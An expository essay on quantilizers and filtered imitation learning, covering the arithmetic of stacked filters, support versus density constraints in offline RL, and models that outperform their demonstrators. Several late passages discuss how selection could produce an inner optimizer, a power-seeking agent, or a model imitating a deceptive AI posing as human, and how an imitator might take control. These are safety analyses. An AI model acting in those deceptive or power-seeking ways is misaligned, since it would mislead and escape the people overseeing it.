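Developers often apply several filters in a row, a practice that *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes as common in preparing pretraining text. The bits of selection from each filter add, and the maximum ratios multiply. Three filters that each keep the top tenth of what reaches them leave one example in 1,000, which is about ten bits of selection and a maximum ratio of 1,000.

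Suppose the company ranks drives by speed, then by fuel use, then by customer ratings, and that these scores are independent. Each filter keeps the top tenth of the remaining drives and raises its own score by 1.76 standard deviations. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, each filter raises quality by 0.88 standard deviations, for a total of 2.63. A single filter on speed that keeps one drive in 1,000 has the same maximum ratio but raises quality by only 1.68. Filtering on several different measures of quality therefore raises quality more for the same worst-case risk.

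Ranking by speed a second time adds much less. The fastest tenth of the fastest tenth are the fastest hundredth, so the average speed score rises only from 1.76 to 2.67. The demonstrations that pass the first filter have similar speeds, with a standard deviation 0.41 times the original, which leaves little variation to select on. The second filter still raises the maximum ratio tenfold. A second filter with a fixed time limit that every remaining demonstration already met would remove nothing and add no risk. Most real filters overlap partly, and their effect falls between these cases.

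The relevant q is the fraction kept by the whole chain of selection steps, including any after training. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, DCLM's full procedure kept 2.1% of the raw crawl's tokens, which is about 5.6 bits of selection. Best-of-16 sampling from the finished model would add up to four more bits. Together, the two steps could make a type of text up to 16 × 48 ≈ 760 times as common as in the crawl, although neither looks extreme on its own.

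### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is an ordinary optimizer with a limit on how many bits it can output. An optimizer must output about ten bits to pick one of 1,000 options, and a filter at q = 0.001 also applies about ten bits of selection.

Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, so that any particular n-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ must then score at least about as well as the best n-bit program. Conversely, an optimizer could choose from a fixed list of random samples from the base distribution. If the list is several times 2ⁿ samples long, at least one sample will almost certainly be in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and giving its position takes about n bits. The quantilizer and an optimizer limited to about n bits of output therefore reach similar scores. The critics conclude that if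 limiting an optimizer's output isn't enough to make it safe, quantilizing isn't either.

The first part fails when the base distribution is human behavior, because an action with a short description can still be rare. "Drive through the shop window" is only five words long, but no driver did it, so no filter can select it. Ten bits of selection can reach only behavior that about one demonstrator in 1,000 shows. The second part holds for any base distribution, but it compares only scores. An optimizer with ten bits of output may choose a program that no human would run, and the 1/q bound on hidden costs does not apply to that optimizer.

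A quantilizer does optimize, as its critics say. Sriraman and Block prove that keeping the top 1/M exactly maximizes a policy's average score minus a penalty for making any behavior more than M times as likely as it is in the base distribution. A quantilizer differs from other optimizers in that this penalty depends on what the demonstrators do.

That protection weakens if the base distribution contains optimizers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, warn that a search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find one that does its own optimizing. Suppose one driver in 1,000 follows a navigation app that minimizes travel time and nothing else. Ten bits of selection are enough to pick out that driver. A clone that learns to follow the app will go wherever the app sends it, and when roadworks close the usual route, the app could send it across a pedestrian square where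 nobody has ever driven.

An agent can also develop some worrying tendencies without maximizing anything exactly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider Pac-Man, in which a player can die at once or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. If changing an agent's goal can redirect it from dying to either fruit, then most goals lead it to survive, because more outcomes are open to a living player. The argument applies to many ways of making decisions, and they suggest that it extends to gaining power in general.

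How far it applies to filtered imitation depends on how much changing the score can redirect the policy. A plain clone is trained without the score, so changing the score doesn't affect it. When whole demonstrations are filtered, the 1/q bound limits how far any score can redirect the policy, and the limit loosens as q shrinks.

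## Whether imitating a selected group is still bounded by human behavior

The 1/q bound limits how much more often a clone of selected drives can do something than the drivers did. People who trust imitation usually rely on the simpler idea that a copy of humans does only what humans do. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the usual expectation about skill, that a clone should replicate its expert but not generally outperform it.

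"What humans do" can mean three things. It can mean that each of the clone's actions is one that some demonstrator might have taken in the same situation (support), that one real person could have produced the whole sequence of actions, or that people commonly behave this way (typicality). A plain clone of the company's drives roughly meets all three conditions, but a policy trained with strong selection can meet the first and fail the other two.

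### Support and typicality

The support of the base distribution D is the set of behaviors that have any probability at all:

$$\mathrm{supp}(D)=\{x : D(x)>0\}$$

Typicality comes from information theory. The surprisal of a sequence x of n choices is −log₂ D(x), which measures in bits how improbable the sequence is. The entropy H is the average surprisal per choice. A sequence is typical if its own surprisal per choice lies within a small tolerance δ of that average:

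$$T_\delta = \Big\{x : \Big|-\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 D(x) - H\Big| \le \delta\Big\}$$

If the choices are independent draws from the same distribution, the typical sequences together have a probability that approaches one as n grows.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. That is 11 million times the probability of any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, and together they have a probability of 8%. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads have a combined probability of 97%. The coin's entropy is 0.971 bits per flip, and with δ = 0.06 the typical sequences are exactly those with 50 to 70 heads. All heads has a surprisal of only 0.737 bits per flip, so the most likely sequence is not typical.

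A filter on whole sequences moves away from typical behavior gradually, because the 1/q bound also limits how much more common untypical behavior can become. About 3% of the coin's sequences fall outside the range of 50 to 70 heads. That share rises to 15% if the filter keeps the tenth of sequences with the most heads, and to 100% if it keeps only the top hundredth.

Taking the most common option at every step has a stronger effect. If 60% of the company's drivers make the same choice in any given segment, independently of their choices in the others, only about one drive in 27,000 includes the most common choice in all 20. A van that always made that choice would drive in a common way in each segment, but hardly any human drives the whole route that way.

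### Matching the drivers or staying within their support

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning disagree about whether a policy should keep its action probabilities close to the demonstrators' (a density constraint) or only avoid actions that the demonstrators never or rarely took (a support constraint). The KL limit behind advantage weighting is a density constraint.

*Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues for support constraints with an example from driving. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when they merge onto a highway, some do it quickly and safely while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A single limit on how far a learner may depart from what drivers do will be too loose at the light or too tight at the merge. In a simulated maze, the recorded behavior was consistent in narrow corridors but included a lot of aimless movement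 in wide rooms. Two methods with density constraints, one of them advantage-weighted regression, got stuck in the rooms. With weaker constraints, they hit the corridor walls. A method that reweights the recorded actions separately in each situation reached the goal 80% of the time.

Singh and colleagues want a policy that matches whichever driver handles each situation best. Its actions would stay within the support of the human demonstrations, but over a whole route it is meant to drive better than any of the people it learned from.

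Support also needs a practical definition, because a network can't learn much about an action that appears once in a million recordings. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as supported if its probability among the demonstrators, μ(a | s), exceeds a threshold ε. They consider it impractical to enforce this in every situation, so their method, SPOT, only requires the average of log μ over the recorded situations to exceed log ε. This allows a rare action if the other actions are common enough. Suppose ε is 0.4, and a van does what 70% of drivers do in 19 of 20 road segments and what one driver in 10,000 does in the other. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.45, so the drive meets the requirement.

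In practice, SPOT looks for the action that maximizes Q(s, a) + λ log μ(a | s), where λ sets the strength of the constraint. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this still favors common actions over better ones inside the support. At the red-light junction, for example, 70% of drivers wait, 25% save a minute on the slip road, and 5% save three minutes by cutting across the forecourt. Under SPOT's rule, every van cuts across the forecourt when λ is below about 1.14 and waits when λ is above that, so no value of λ selects the slip road.

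Gao and colleagues instead apply one fixed penalty to every action outside the support and none to any action inside it. With ε = 0.1 and a penalty worth more than two minutes, every van takes the slip road. On D4RL's medium-quality hopper recordings, their method scored 100.9 against SPOT's 86.0. On half-cheetah recordings that included expert data, two older methods did slightly better. This fits their argument, since freedom inside the support matters most when the common behavior is mediocre. However, the penalty switches on abruptly at the threshold, so the method needs a more accurate estimate of how common each action is.

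Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put both kinds of constraint on one scale. With k for the position on that scale and β for the temperature, their formula is

$$\pi_k(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)^{k}\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

At k = 0 only the support matters, and at k = 1 the formula is the one for advantage weighting. Their algorithm adjusts k during training. The table applies the formula to the junction with β = 1.

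| k | Wait | Slip road | Forecourt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At k = 0, the number of drivers who took an action makes no difference. If one driver in a thousand had driven onto the pavement and saved four minutes, the policy would do the same 70% of the time, compared with 2% at k = 1. A high k doesn't imitate the drivers faithfully either. At k = 5 almost every van waits, although 30% of the drivers didn't, because the policy favors the single most likely behavior over the typical mixture.

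A support constraint therefore gives only a weak guarantee against rare harms. An action whose probability among the demonstrators is just above the threshold ε can become up to 1/ε times as likely. With ε = 0.01, a sequence of 20 such actions can become up to 10⁴⁰ times as likely.

### Why support excludes almost nothing for a language model

A language model gives each possible next token a number z and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

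$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(z_{y'}/\tau)}$$

Here τ is the sampling temperature, which is usually 1. Lowering it makes the model favor its most likely tokens more. An exponential is always positive, so every token has some probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible text is in the model's support, including instructions for a crime that no human has ever thought of. Requiring the model to stay within its own support therefore doesn't rule out any text.

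A threshold on the probability of the whole text doesn't fix this. As a hypothetical example, if the tokens of an ordinary article have a geometric mean probability of 1/4, a 1,000-token article has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰². A text that repeats one word might reach 0.99 per token once the pattern is clear, which gives about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the next 1,000 tokens. Any threshold low enough to admit the article also admits the repetitive text.

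A typicality test would reject the repetition because its surprisal is about 0.01 bits per token, compared with 2 bits for the article. But it would accept a well-written lie whose words are about as predictable as those of an honest article, because typicality in this sense depends only on how probable a text is. The test can therefore detect strange text but can't distinguish good behavior from bad.

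The human version of the support test has a similar weakness, because among billions of people, somebody has probably done almost any short action that is physically possible. The test becomes stricter for longer sequences of actions, but only if it applies to the whole sequence and not to each step.

### Drives and people that do not exist

Suppose a policy drives each of the route's 20 segments as the fastest 1% of drivers do. If speed in one segment is independent of speed in the others, the chance that a driver does this on all 20 is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If 8 billion people had driven the route once an hour since the Big Bang, they would have made about 10²⁴ drives, and the chance that any of them matched the policy would be about one in 10¹⁶.

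The example is extreme because it treats segments as independent, when a driver who is fast in one segment is often fast in the next. If 1% of drivers are experts who reach that speed in half of their segments, about one drive in 100 million would match the policy. If those experts reached it in every segment, one drive in 100 would match. Whether the policy is superhuman therefore depends on how consistent the best people are, which a designer can measure only from recordings of whole drives.

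A clone that combines steps from several drivers can also be dangerous in a way that none of them is. One driver might approach a junction fast because she always brakes hard there, while another brakes gently because he always arrives slowly. A clone that sees only the current segment can copy her fast approach and his gentle braking. Filtering whole drives doesn't fully prevent this, because such a clone can still switch between drivers' habits partway along the route. A memory of the drive so far may make such switches less likely, and memory has helped clones trained on demonstrations from several robot operators.

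The same problem arises with character. Suppose a designer wants a model to imitate people in the top tenth for each of ten traits, such as honesty, patience and medical knowledge. If the traits are independent, one person in 10 billion qualifies, so a population of 8 billion would contain 0.8 such people on average. An eleventh trait would lower the average to 0.08.

Real traits often go together. If each pair of the ten traits had a correlation of 0.5 and all ten followed a joint normal distribution, about one person in 600, or 13 million people worldwide, would be in the top tenth for every trait. But other traits conflict, and there may be no one in the top tenth for both caution and boldness.

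When no document meets every criterion, the result depends on the selection method. If a designer applies a chain of filters to whole documents, no data will be left, and the designer will notice. If the designer instead labels text for ten traits separately, they can ask for all ten at once and get no warning that no training document has all ten labels. The network then has to extrapolate, as it does when guidance pushes it beyond the data, and there is no demonstration to check the result against.

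### Models that outperform the people they copied

A composite can also be better than every person who contributed to it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of games from lichess.org, a public chess site. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. A rating measures playing strength, and a player rated 500 higher than an opponent can expect to take about 95% of the points in their games. The models received no information about ratings.

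With the sampling temperature close to zero (0.001), the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives a rating nearer 1450 for the 1000 model. The 1500 model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues estimated these ratings indirectly. They first rated the chess program Stockfish against bots that imitate human players, with a margin of error of about 50 points, and then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish. That margin is far too small to explain the 1000 model's gain of around 500 points.

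The low temperature was essential. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer in each situation, a perfect clone cannot do better on average than the best of them. The clone's behavior is an average of theirs, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards. If two drivers take 28 and 32 minutes, their clone takes 30 on average.

Near zero temperature, the model instead plays the move it considers most likely, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move and the other 60% are split evenly among ten different mistakes. A plain clone finds the best move 40% of the time, while the low-temperature model finds it every time. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but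 by more than five points in some positions.

The model always plays the move that players most often make. If 40% of players would choose that move each time, the chance that a player would choose it for 38 moves, about the length of the model's games, is less than one in 10¹⁵. Nobody rated 1000 plays a whole game that way, even though the model stays well inside the support and plays as well as many real people.

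For the vote to help, demonstrators must also make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in the dataset that included stronger players, and they suggest this is why the 1500 model did not improve. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 is not simply a stronger player who makes random errors. A vote may therefore help less when only the best demonstrators are selected. A vote also strengthens any bad habit that most people share. If 60% of drivers roll through a stop sign, a model that follows the majority always will.

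Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the work to facts. They built an invented network of people, places and relationships, simulated many "experts" who each knew only part of it, and trained GPT-2 on the experts' paragraphs, some of which contained errors. In one experiment, 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made unrelated mistakes about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but only about as many as a single expert when it sampled at a temperature of 1. On an average question, 20 experts agree on the right answer and the other 80 give scattered answers.

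The next experiment covered experts with different specialties, who may share misconceptions about other subjects. Voting would fail there, but the model reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both only if

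$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where r is an expert's average reward on question x and g is the chance that the text about x comes from that expert. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject. Over both subjects, each of them is right half the time, but a plain clone is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. This takes no filter and no low temperature. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it, because their experts are equally likely to answer every question.

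Some questions required combining two facts that no single expert knew. A one-billion-parameter model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%. Each step in these written-out answers repeated a fact that one expert knew, but no expert could have produced the whole answer.

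These experiments used an invented world and small models, and they did not test whether a model can find facts outside its sources' combined knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. The results show that a clone can beat its demonstrators, but it may still be limited to what all the demonstrators know together.

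### Arguments about the human ceiling

Carey regards exact imitation as safe in theory, even when a score can miss large benefits and large harms. He thinks the drawback is that projects imitating human reasoning could produce faster but not better thought. Such projects include emulating a brain and dividing a problem among many copies of a human-like reasoner. A copy that ran 100 times as fast as a person would do ten years of thinking in about five weeks.

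Zhang and colleagues' proof supports this view when every demonstrator faces the same situations and the model samples at a temperature of 1. The chess and specialist results show how relaxing either condition can produce a model that is better than any one source. A fast imitator could also reach ideas that no human has had yet, because an imitator of a person who can learn should also be able to learn, although each step might be one that a person could take.

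Jermyn warns that selecting for very rare quality could make a model imitate a deceptive AI. Mild selection brings the model closer to the best real experts. Tighter selection might make it imitate one of those experts on the best day of their life, and then an expert more capable than anyone alive. Past that point, the request no longer describes a real person, and the most likely source of such text may not be human.

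By Bayes' rule, requesting better work can quickly make a non-human author more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deceptive AI posing as a person wrote one document in a million, and humans wrote the rest. A request for work in the top tenth would almost certainly select a human author. But if the request is for work so good that humans produce it once in 10¹⁰ documents and the AI once in 100, the AI's share is 10⁻⁸ against 10⁻¹⁰ for humans, so 99% of matching documents come from the AI. Current models already learn partly from non-human text, since a language model wrote nearly a third of the pretraining dataset Nemotron-CC.

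The example depends on the model having learned to imitate such an AI. The training data might contain none, and the model would then have to invent one from fiction or from its general knowledge of how deception works. How likely this is is a matter of judgment, but strong selection clearly changes whom the model imitates as well as how well it performs.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky questions the ceiling on different grounds. He argues that predicting all the text on the internet can take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. For example, someone can choose the primes 1009 and 2003, multiply them and write "2,021,027 = 1009 × 2003". A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the rest. Factoring is much harder than multiplying, and nobody knows a practical method for numbers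 hundreds of digits long.

Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and writes the product followed by its factors. The text is ordinary, but predicting it perfectly would require the ability to factor the product, which its author lacked. Anyone could then use the model to factor a product whose factors nobody knows. Restricting a model to typical human text therefore puts no firm limit on what it can do when the prompt contains a hard problem.

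Critics in the comments accept the conclusion but dispute the comparison behind it. One calls it a type error to say that predicting text is harder than being human, because human brains also predict their sensory input and could in principle get better at it without limit. Yudkowsky replies that he was only rebutting the claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Another critic sees no reason to think that real networks will predict text well enough for this to matter, and adds that text which manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, since none of the sources would write it.

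That last point is close to Cohen and Hutter's central argument that plain imitation is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from any person. The critic and Yudkowsky can both be right, because the critic is discussing what a model would do and Yudkowsky is discussing what it could do.

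Filtering whole demonstrations preserves much of Cohen and Hutter's argument. If nobody in the full dataset ever took over the world, nobody in the best tenth did either. But the argument requires an accurate imitator, and filtering leaves less data to learn from. The argument is also weaker for policies that combine the best steps from many people, since such a composite is easy to tell apart from any real person even when it works as designed.

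Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also sees the appeal of imitation, since a system that never does anything its user wouldn't do rules out most catastrophes in a simple way. But he doubts that designers can build a pure imitator. Humans and machines have different abilities, so a machine will be unable to copy a person exactly in any complex task. Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates a goal it cannot meet.

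In Chen and colleagues' spoon example, a person can reliably lift the spoon with a grip that fails for the robot, so the robot may need a grip that no demonstrator used. Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximization, for example by training the system to get the highest rating for how well it reproduces the intended behavior. But this reintroduces a score that the system can exploit, so he also thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation. Stricter selection makes that repair harder, because the behavior of the most skilled people tends to be furthest from what the machine can do.
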